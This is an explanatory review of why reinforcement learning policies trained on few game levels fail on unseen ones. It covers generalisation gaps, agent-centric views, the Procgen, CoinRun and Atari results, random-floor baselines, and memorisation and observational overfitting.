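# Why reinforcement learning policies fail on unseen levels, and whether agent-centric observations help

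## Levels, policies and points of view

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers often train programs on video games, which have built-in scores and can be run millions of times. However, a program that has learnt to play a fixed set of levels well often plays other levels of the same game badly.

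Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of this in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They built a stripped-down version of the dungeon game Zelda with no walls, only a key and a door. The player starts in the middle of the map and has to fetch the key, then reach the door. Both objects were to the player's left in every training level and to the right in every test level. The program mastered the training levels but kept walking left on the test levels. Walking left and walking to the key had earned the same reward throughout training, so the program had no way to learn which one the researchers wanted.

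### The basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, in this case the game. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the field's key concepts, describes their interaction as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen as a grid of colour values, and picks an action, such as pressing the left button. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that might be 1 for picking up the key and 0 for an ordinary step. An episode is a sequence of these steps from start to finish, typically one attempt at one level.

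The return is the total reward collected in an episode, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. Many training algorithms use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count a little more. Test scores are usually undiscounted returns.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers (weights) that takes the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Training changes the weights to raise the expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the game and in the policy's choices.

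OpenAI also separates the observation from the state, which is the complete description of the environment at a given moment. The agent faces partial observability when the observation leaves out something it needs to choose the best action. For example, part of the map may be off the screen, or the observation may be a single still frame, which does not show which way an object is moving. An early version of the platform game CoinRun painted the player's velocity onto the image. The later version dropped this, and the game became much harder for trained agents.

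### Training levels and test levels

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal set-up. It treats a game as a family of decision problems, called a contextual Markov decision process, with one problem for each level c in a set C. The available actions are the same in every level. The variable c, called the context, determines everything that differs between levels, such as the position of the walls or the colour of the background. The level can change between episodes but not during one. In games with a level generator, c is the random seed from which the generator builds the level.

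Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on level c, and R(π, C′) for the average of that quantity over a set of levels C′. The learning algorithm gets a finite training set C_train and a budget of steps to spend on it. The experimenter then freezes the weights and measures R(π, C_test) on other levels, with no further learning. This is the sense of "zero-shot" in the titles of both papers. The generalisation gap is

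GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

Suppose a policy averages 8 points on its training levels and 3 on unseen ones, a gap of 5. A policy that has learnt nothing and averages 1 point everywhere has a gap of 0, so, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a small gap doesn't show that a policy is good. They add that if the test levels are easier than the training levels, a policy can show no gap and still have generalised poorly. They still find the gap useful because an algorithm with a small gap gives better assurance that performance after deployment will stay close to performance in training, even if a rival scores higher on the test. They recommend using the test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. This seems right, but the test return also needs a baseline, such as the return of a policy that picks its actions at random on the same levels.

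The difficulty of the test depends on where the unseen levels come from. In the easier version, the same generator makes the training and test levels. The experimenter trains on a few hundred seeds and tests on the full range of seeds, so the test levels are new but of a familiar kind. Out-of-distribution levels differ systematically from the training levels. For example, they may be larger, more crowded, or designed by a person when the training levels were generated by an algorithm. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained policies on generated levels, then tested them on both new generated levels and levels designed by people. Their generators also have a difficulty setting between 0 and 1, and in two of their four games a higher setting gives the player a larger area to move in.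 In those two games, training at a low setting and testing at a high one would therefore test the policies on larger maps.

The always-left policy failed a severe out-of-distribution test. Ye and colleagues used 1,190 training levels, which covered every possible placement of the key and the door on the left side, so adding more levels of that kind could not have exposed the mistake. But when a policy fails on levels from the same generator, a larger training set can supply the missing variety.

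Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that let an experimenter choose only the seed. The experimenter can vary the number of training levels but cannot, for example, make the maps larger while holding everything else fixed. This makes it hard to tell which property of the new levels caused a policy to fail.

### What the network does with an image

Most of these policies process the screen image with a convolutional network, which is built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights (say 3 by 3 pixels) that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. A filter tuned to the shape of a key gives a high value wherever a key appears. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps to detect larger, more complicated patterns. Because the same weights apply at every position, a key that moves to the right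 produces the same response, shifted to the right. This property is called translation equivariance, and it holds only approximately because of the image borders and because many filters move several pixels at a time.

The usual design loses this property near the end of the network. To choose an action, the network flattens the last feature maps into one long list of values and passes the list to a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each entry. If the last convolutional layer produces 32 maps of 7 by 7 cells, the list has 1,568 entries. A key on the left of the screen and a key on the right then activate different entries with different weights, so what the network learns about the left-hand entries may not carry over to the right-hand ones. Ye and colleagues trained a network of this form, with three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer.

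A network of this kind reacts only to its present input. If two moments look the same on screen, it gives the same action probabilities in both, even when the right action depends on something that happened a minute ago. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the more general agent with an internal state z. After each action a and new observation o, an update function computes

zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁),

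and the policy chooses its next action from z instead of directly from o. A recurrent network is a learnt version of this update. It carries a list of numbers from step to step, in which it can keep, for example, a trace of a corridor that has left the screen. A cheaper substitute is frame stacking, which feeds the last few images in together. Ye and colleagues stacked four, which is enough to reveal motion and no help with anything older. Memory does not break the rule against further learning, since the weights stay fixed during the test. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow a policy to adapt within an episode in this way.

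### Three points of view

The same level can be shown to the network in very different ways. In a static view, the camera does not follow the player. In Pac-Man, for example, the whole maze stays on the screen while a small figure moves through it. Ye and colleagues also count a view as static if it changes only rarely, such as when the player walks into the next room. The advantage of a static view is that nothing on the board is hidden. The drawback, as they see it, is that the network has to track a small blob of pixels to know where the player is, while also learning what each action does.

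An agent-centric third-person view shows the player from outside but keeps the player at a fixed place in the image. In the early Pokémon games, for example, the character stays in the middle of the screen and the map moves, so when the character steps left, everything else shifts right. A key two cells to the left of the player therefore appears at the same pixels wherever the two are in the level. In the static view, the same situation produces a different image for every location.

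In a first-person view, as in Doom, the camera sits at the player's eyes. Whatever is straight ahead appears in the middle of the picture, the scene turns when the player turns, and walls hide what is behind them. A first-person view is therefore always agent-centric, but an agent-centric view need not be first-person, as Ye and colleagues note in a footnote. Pokémon's view, for example, is agent-centric but keeps north at the top whichever way the character faces.

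Pac-Man's camera and Doom's differ in where the picture is centred, which direction counts as "up", and how much of the level is visible. A designer can change these separately, for example by centring the picture on the player while still showing the entire map, with blank padding where the map ends. A designer can also change all three, by centring the picture on the player, rotating it and cropping it to the nearest few cells.

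Ye and colleagues hypothesised that deep reinforcement learning does not easily learn generalisable policies from static third-person views, but can do so when the same game is shown from a more agent-centric view. Part of their motivation was what they called the anecdotal observation that policies for games like Doom did not seem to have this problem. This is weak evidence, since Doom differs from an arcade game in far more than its camera. They also note that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, another success with an agent-centric view, learned through competition between teams of learning agents, which keeps producing new situations and could explain good generalisation by itself. A useful test therefore has to keep the game fixed and change only the view.

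### The games that researchers use

The General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI) contains more than 180 two-dimensional arcade-like games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020). A short text file defines each game's objects and rules. Each level is a grid of characters that stand for objects, so a researcher can write a new level in minutes. The framework began as a test of planning programs, which could use a simulator to look ahead before they moved. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018), Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues connected it to OpenAI Gym, a common interface for learning agents. In that version, the agent gets the screen image and the reward but no simulator.

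Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues designed Procgen, a set of 16 games with level generators, to measure generalisation (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Every game uses images of 64 by 64 pixels and the same 15 actions. Each level's seed determines its artwork as well as its layout. In Maze, the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting, and testing on the full range of levels in both. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the 200-level version as common practice.

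The choice of 200 levels was deliberate. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted a Procgen competition in 2020, explained that this number keeps the gap in many of the games neither too large nor too small, which makes improvements easier to measure. A gap on Procgen is therefore useful for comparing methods but less useful for estimating how often policies fail in general.

Procgen also mixes points of view. Cobbe and colleagues describe CaveFlyer and Jumper as partially observable by default. Maze, Heist, Miner and Dodgeball are partially observable only in a special memory mode, which restricts the image to a small patch around the player and enlarges the world. In the default games, policies with and without recurrent memory score about the same. An average over all 16 games is therefore weak evidence about any particular view.

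Small grid worlds are the third kind of test bed. They need little compute, and it is easy to change one feature at a time. In MiniGrid, the most common, the world is a square of tiles, each either empty or holding one object such as a wall, door, key or ball. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. *RIDE* (2020) describes its default observation as the 7 by 7 tiles in the direction it faces, with nothing visible through walls or closed doors. Farama's MiniGrid documentation specifies three numbers per visible tile instead of pixels, so each observation is 147 numbers. The default view is therefore already centred on the agent, turned to its heading and cropped, and an experimenter who wants a static view for comparison has to switch it on.

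MiniHack, a more elaborate grid game, offers both kinds of observation. According to MiniHack's *Observation Spaces*, an agent can receive the full screen of 24 by 80 characters or a crop centred on its own position, which is 9 by 9 cells by default.

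## How trained policies score on levels they have not seen

The always-left policy failed on levels that Ye and colleagues designed to expose it. Policies trained on ordinary levels of ordinary games also fail on new levels, sometimes scoring lower than random button presses. How badly they fail depends heavily on the number of training levels, and the measured score also depends on how the tester picks the policy's actions.

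### Training on one level, four levels or a generator

Justesen and colleagues used four GVGAI games. Their version of Zelda has walls and enemies as well as the key and the door, and the player can kill the enemies for extra points. In Boulderdash, the player collects at least ten gems and then heads for an exit while boulders fall and enemies attack. In Frogs, a copy of Frogger, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach the top of the map. In Solarfox, the player moves constantly and must collect gems while dodging bullets. They had five human-designed levels for each game, numbered 0 to 4, as well as their own level generators.

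They trained the policies with advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the network also estimates the expected return, and training makes an action more likely if the outcome beats that estimate. They repeated most training runs four times and gave each policy 30 attempts at every test set. They also published the score of random actions and the highest possible score, which makes their results easier to interpret than many later ones.

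Computing costs limited the tests of fixed training levels to Zelda. These are the Zelda scores after 60 million steps:

| Training levels | Score on the training levels | Score on other human-designed levels | Score on new generated levels, highest difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 to 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Level 4 only | 5.93 | −0.51 to 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 to 8.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
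| Generated, highest difficulty | – | −0.62 to 2.88 | 3.56 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | – | 0.96 to 3.35 | 4.28 |
| Random actions | – | −0.11 to 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Maximum | – | 8 to 10 | 6.87 |

The policy trained on level 0 came close to the maximum score of 8 on that level, but it scored lower than random actions on three of the other four human-designed levels. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to 1.91, which is only about a quarter of the maximum but well above the 0.18 that random actions scored there. Justesen and colleagues call this kind of improvement marginal, which understates it.

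In the generator runs, every episode used a new level. The "rising difficulty" version started with the easiest levels, then raised the difficulty setting by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. Both versions did much better on new generated levels than the policies trained on fixed levels. However, on human-designed level 4, which differs in style from the generated levels, they scored only −0.62 and 0.96, less than the policy trained on the other four human-designed levels.

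Results in the other three games were mixed. In Solarfox, a policy trained on the hardest generated levels scored 32.43 on new levels of that kind and between 21.83 and 43.96 on the human-designed ones, where the maximum score ranged from 32 to 70. The policy transferred well, but this result comes from a single training run. In Boulderdash, policies trained the same way earned 28% of the maximum score on new generated levels and 10% to 20% on human-designed ones. In Frogs, a policy trained only on the hardest levels learned nothing. A policy trained on levels of rising difficulty won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none of the human-designed levels.

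To see whether the generators caused the poor transfer to human-designed levels, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game, reduced each level to two numbers and plotted them together with the human-designed levels. In Boulderdash, all the human-designed levels were far from the generated ones. In Frogs, level 4 has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. The policy also lost the other human-designed Frogs levels, although they were near a cluster of generated levels, and the researchers could not explain why. In Zelda, the plot had no outliers, but transfer to the human-designed levels was still poor, so being close to generated levels on this kind of plot is evidently not enough for good transfer.

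### How many levels are enough

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) varied only the number of training levels. Their main game was CoinRun, in which the character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies, saws and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, so the score amounts to the percentage of levels completed. They also built CoinRun-Platforms, a larger and harder version with several coins, and RandomMazes, in which the player looks for the exit of a maze.

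They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training lasted 256 million steps in CoinRun and RandomMazes and 2 billion in CoinRun-Platforms, however many levels the policy had. The test levels came from the same generator. These are some of their results with the convolutional network from IMPALA, an earlier training system:

| Game | Training levels | Training score | Test score |
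| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun (%) | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| | 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| | 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| RandomMazes (%) | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| | 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| CoinRun-Platforms (points) | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| | 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

In all three games, the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels closes with enough training levels, but the number needed ranges from a few thousand to tens of thousands. A smaller, three-layer network did worse in CoinRun and still had a gap of 12 points with 4,000 training levels.

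Scores at the low end of the CoinRun curve are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look. In *Rogue-Gym*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) found that an agent choosing at random between moving right and jumping right completed about 62% of CoinRun levels. A policy that trained on 100 levels and completed 67% of new ones may therefore have learnt little that carries over beyond "go right and jump".

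In these experiments, centring the view on the agent did not make up for having too few training levels. CoinRun's image already keeps the character in the middle, and RandomMazes shows only the 9 by 9 cells around the player, but the policies still had gaps of 33 and 24 points with the smallest training sets. Cobbe and colleagues did not train a policy on a static view of the same games, so their results don't show whether centring helped.

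In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The rise is surprising because in ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels works as an implicit curriculum, because a policy that learns a general skill on some levels can use it on others.

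The same pattern appeared across Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies for each of the 16 games on between 100 and 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps. Small training sets led to large gaps between scores on training levels and unseen levels in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a few games the gap was small only because the policy also scored poorly on the training levels.

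Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, as in most commercial games. The policy always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and returned to the first after a failure. In most of the games, policies became competent over the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in a random order, they found that the policies had learnt almost nothing about the game in general. Progress through a fixed sequence of levels is therefore poor evidence of skill at the game.

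### Ten dungeons and forty dungeons

Kanagawa and Kaneko also studied very small training sets, using Rogue-Gym, their simple version of the dungeon game Rogue. The player explores rooms and corridors on a screen of 32 by 16 characters, looking for gold and the stairs down. They removed the enemies and items to make the game easier, and gave 50 points for each new floor in addition to the reward for gold.

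Six versions of PPO were trained on 10 dungeons and tested on 1,000 others. All six far outscored random actions on the training dungeons. On the new dungeons, all six at first outscored random actions, but four got worse as training continued and finished below the random score. The two that stayed above it were a version with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and a version that also learnt to compress the screen into a few separate factors. Both still scored much lower on the new dungeons than on the training ones.

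Kanagawa and Kaneko then trained three of the versions on 20 and 40 dungeons. Test scores rose for all three, although only slightly for the version that compressed the screen. For the large network without regularisation, the test score still declined during training with 20 dungeons but stayed roughly flat with 40.

The researchers also compared two policies in one new dungeon, where the gold was above the player and the stairs were to the right. A policy trained on 10 dungeons without regularisation moved left with a probability of 85% and later got stuck in a corridor, averaging 0.6 points over ten attempts. A policy trained on 40 dungeons with L2 regularisation averaged 503.9 points, though it gave the move towards the gold a probability of only 1%. The researchers picked a relatively easy dungeon, and the policies differed in both regularisation and number of training levels, so the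 comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Atari games with small changes

Atari games have been the most common test bed for deep reinforcement learning, and most researchers train and test on the same version of each game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested how policies trained on one version perform when the game changes slightly. They recoloured objects, froze enemies or swapped a maze by altering values in the emulated console's memory as the game ran. Most of the changes make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so a drop in score can't simply mean that the task became harder.

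They tested six training algorithms on 17 games with 32 changes in total. Every policy had trained for 200 million frames on the original game only. The table gives some of the scores for PPO and for IMPALA, which held up best:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 |
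| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Boxing: the player is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: all the blocks are red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

The new maze is the closest of these changes to an unseen level, since only the layout differs. PPO lost 95% of its score there. The Kangaroo result has a different cause. The player can earn points by punching monkeys or by climbing to a baby kangaroo, and the policies had learnt to punch monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, the policies never climbed to the baby. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and policies had learnt to rely on the paddle's position.

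Some changes did no harm, such as the red blocks in Breakout for PPO. A few helped a great deal. In StarGunner, a shooting game, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 when the flying enemies stopped moving. The overall pattern is still clear. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated a performance change that takes the random score R into account:

PC = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

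Here M is the policy's score, and a PC of −100% means that the policy does no better than random actions. On the 15 changes also tested with people, IMPALA's performance fell by more than 50% in 10 games, and the other algorithms' performance fell further.

For the human comparison, about 130 people recruited online each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, people did noticeably worse in the new maze, although their scores fell less than those of any policy. The researchers suggest that people were tired, or that they too had settled on a safe route through the old maze.

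The experiment does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. People had years of experience with games and pictures before their ten minutes of practice, while the policies had seen only one version of one game. The experiment does establish that a high score on that version is a poor predictor of scores on nearby versions. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) have since rewritten more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* so that researchers can change their rules directly. They trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on a wider range of changes without retraining. Scores again mostly fell, and improvements were rare.

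### The random floor

Two of these experiments included a measured random score, which showed that some policies did worse than random. Many Procgen results lack such a comparison. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) provides it for eight of the games. Keshari's random floor is the average return of a policy that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability, measured on the same levels and with the same test program as the trained policies.

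Keshari trained PPO on the usual 200 easy levels of each game for 8 million steps, using two network designs and three random seeds, which gave six policies per game. Keshari then tested every policy on its training levels and on 100 unseen levels, with 384 episodes for each combination of policy, level set and way of choosing actions.

There are two common ways of choosing actions in a test. Suppose that a policy gives left a probability of 30%, right 28% and every other action less. The tester can sample from these probabilities, so that the agent goes left 30% of the time. Or the tester can always take the most probable action, which is called greedy or argmax selection. In this example, the greedy agent always goes left. If one action has nearly all the probability, the two methods give the same behaviour. Otherwise they can produce very different scores from identical weights:

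| Game | Random floor, unseen levels | Sampled, unseen levels | Greedy, unseen levels | Gap, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
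| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

With sampled actions, the policies score clearly above the floor on five of the eight games: StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball. They probably do on BigFish and BossFight too, but the six policies' scores varied too much for the statistical test to confirm this. Their score on Heist is indistinguishable from the floor. Each Heist level gives a reward of either 0 or 10, so the scores mean that sampled actions solved about 29% of the unseen levels and random actions about 32%.

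A policy's score can depend heavily on whether its actions are sampled or chosen greedily. In Miner, sampled actions scored five times as high as random play, and greedy actions scored only about half as high as random play. All six policies showed this pattern. There is no simple correction for it, because greedy selection did better than sampling in FruitBot.

Choosing the most probable action can be worse than choosing at random. Keshari's main suggestion is that a policy with no strong preference still has one action slightly ahead in each situation. Greedy selection takes that action every time, so the agent can repeat the same failing move until the episode ends, where a random agent would eventually get unstuck by chance. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions often do the same thing. In Miner, for example, the three leftward moves are identical, so a policy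 might give moving left the highest total probability but split it three ways, leaving some other action as the most probable one.

Keshari tested the second idea by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable group. This changed the choice on 38% of the steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores stayed below the floor. The result supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because the grouping missed actions that are equivalent only in some situations.

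The duplicate actions also distort a common training diagnostic, entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are, from 0 when the policy is certain to ln 15 ≈ 2.71 when all 15 actions are equally likely. High entropy can suggest that the policy has not finished learning. Using thresholds Keshari chose, entropy flagged six of the eight games, but in four of those six the sampled policy was clearly above the floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

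### What this changes in reading a gap

The policies for Miner and Heist have almost the same generalisation gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but they do not generalise equally well. In Miner, the policy beats random actions by 6.24 points on the training levels and by 4.76 on unseen ones, so about three quarters of its advantage carries over. In Heist, the policy scores 0.88 points above random on the training levels, which is not statistically significant, and slightly below random on unseen ones.

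The same problem appears when training continues, because the gap can grow whether a policy is getting better at unseen levels, getting worse at them, or learning nothing about them. Keshari trained policies for three of the games for 25 million steps, and the gap grew in all three. In StarPilot, the return on unseen levels rose from 18.35 to 27.87, but the training return rose even more. In FruitBot, the training return rose while the return on unseen levels fell slightly. In Heist, the training return rose from 4.42 to 6.94 while the return on unseen levels stayed at the floor.

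Comparisons between methods need the same care. In the longer Heist runs, one network design had a gap 1.06 points smaller than the other, a statistically significant difference. But both designs scored close to a random policy on unseen levels, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that one generalises better. Whether the two designs differed significantly on unseen levels also depended on which test levels were drawn. Procgen draws them at random unless the tester fixes the seed, and across three draws the p-value for this difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

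Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which action rule other researchers use. Eleven of them test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample actions from policies like these. Nine of the eleven don't set the rule explicitly in their test code, but take it from a default setting or from code written for training. Six of the eleven also report a running average collected during training, which mixes scores from successive versions of the policy.

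Comparing scores across papers can be misleading because papers may measure them differently. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, scores Procgen policies greedily and on the training levels. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and each project measured its training and test scores in the same way. Keshari recommends that researchers state the action rule, fix the random seeds and report the random floor, which takes minutes to measure, for both the training and test levels.

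The short training limits some of these findings. Keshari trained for eight million steps, about a third of the 25 million that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for easy levels, and left out the usual rescaling of rewards. As a result, the policies were weak, averaging 0.19 on unseen levels on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy trained with the screen hidden and 1 is roughly the best achievable score. Briefly trained policies also tend to spread their probabilities more widely across actions, which is when the two action rules disagree. Keshari did not train for longer on Miner, so the greedy score there might recover under standard training.

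The Heist result is better supported. After 25 million steps, sampled actions scored 3.00 on unseen levels and greedy actions scored 0.92, both still below the floor of 3.15. Keshari also estimates from a graph in the original Procgen paper that Cobbe and colleagues' Heist policies ended near 2 on unseen levels. However, the longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game and the shorter ones used 16, so the changes between 8 and 25 million steps are not due to training time alone.

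In games where a simple habit scores well, a policy trained with the screen hidden is a better baseline than random actions. In CoinRun, such a policy scores about 5, since running right is often enough. Keshari's policies scored 5.72, well above the random floor of 3.28 but barely above the hidden-screen score. In Dodgeball, they beat random actions but scored below the hidden-screen policy's 1.5.

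### Pretrained models on unfamiliar games

Not all current AI systems fail this badly on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with a set of unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of them and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Such models learn from an enormous range of material before they play a new game, whereas the policies in the experiments above started from random weights and learned only from their training levels.

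## Why reward maximisation on few levels produces memorised behaviour

A policy can collect the rewards in its training levels by learning the game, by recognising each level and repeating what worked there, or by following some detail that happens to mark the right action in every training level. A high return on those levels doesn't show which of these the policy has learned, and when there are few levels, recognising them can even earn a higher return than playing well in general.

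### Memorising levels that have no pattern

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) measured how much a policy can memorise by making the rewards random. In their grid game, the player collects two objects worth 1 point each, avoids two that subtract 1 point each, and ends the episode by taking a key worth 0.1. A perfect score is 2.1. The player loses a point if it runs out of time after 200 steps, so an untrained policy usually scores below zero.

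In the randomised version, each object's reward in a training level had a probability p of changing sign. The signs stayed the same whenever that level came up again. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance says nothing about its reward, so a policy can only score well by remembering the individual levels. The test levels kept the normal rewards. These are the scores of convolutional networks in the simplest maze, an empty room of 9 by 9 cells:

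| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The networks memorised 1,000 patternless levels almost perfectly, but networks of the same kind trained on 1,000 normal levels scored 2.0 on new ones. The capacity to memorise therefore makes failure on new levels possible but not inevitable. Larger convolutional networks memorised more of the 10,000 random levels (1.6 against 1.2), and when trained on at least 100 normal levels they did no worse on new ones, so shrinking the network would not obviously fix the problem.

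*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Policies trained on one seed easily fitted random rewards. Fitting them was much harder with 100 seeds, and the policies learned the true reward instead unless the experimenters randomised all of it.

Zhang and colleagues also examined a memorising policy trained on ten normal mazes with corridors. It played a training maze almost perfectly, but when they started it from a different cell of the same maze, it got stuck in a corner until time ran out. However, it still collected everything when the game replaced its chosen action with the one it had chosen a step earlier, even at a 99% replacement rate. The policy had evidently learned how to respond at places on or near its usual route, rather than memorising a fixed list of moves, and this was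 enough to absorb small disturbances. Adding random disturbances to the training levels is therefore a poor substitute for testing on new ones.

### Details that track progress

A policy can go wrong by relying on details that track its progress, even if it doesn't recognise whole levels. In a side-scrolling game, for example, an on-screen clock advances as the character does, so a policy can use the digits in place of the character's position. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports this in Sonic the Hedgehog. Policies were trained on 47 levels with a reward for moving right, then tested on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

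Song and colleagues then trained a policy that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points, the score at which they stopped training. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test score from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small compared with the remaining gap between training and test scores. Either the policy relied on other details instead, such as the clouds, or most of the failure had a different cause.

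They call this observational overfitting, and they explain it with a simple model. The observation has two parts. One encodes the state of the game s in the same way in every level, and the other encodes it in a way specific to level θ:

o = (W_c s, W_θ s).

Both matrices preserve all the information in s, with W_cᵀW_c = W_θᵀW_θ = I. Suppose that the best action is a = Ps. The policy can then compute

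a = αPW_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α)PW_θᵀ(W_θ s) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps,

which is correct for every value of α. A policy trained on this one level has no reason to prefer α = 1, which ignores the level-specific part. On another level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s, which is generally wrong. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version of the task that ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the level-specific term. In their experiments with a longer task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. If that holds more widely, cutting irrelevant pixels out of an image should help even when no single one of them matters much.

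The choice of network also affects how easily a policy uses such details. Song and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on only the level-specific part of the observation, in a linear control task. The smallest could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger IMPALA could not memorise even two. The networks that memorised less also generalised better in CoinRun. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor guide to how much it will memorise in practice.

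### Why repeated levels reward speed-running

The linear model explains why training may fail to discourage level-specific behaviour. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) argue in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that training on repeated levels encourages such behaviour.

We can treat a level as a fixed function from a sequence of actions to a sequence of images and rewards. On an unfamiliar CoinRun level, a player cannot know what lies beyond the edge of the screen and has to approach each jump with some care. On a level the player has seen many times, the same button presses always have the same result, so the player can take a running jump knowing that the landing spot is clear. Human speed-runners play this way. The best policy for a small set of levels identifies which level it is in and follows the fastest route for that level.

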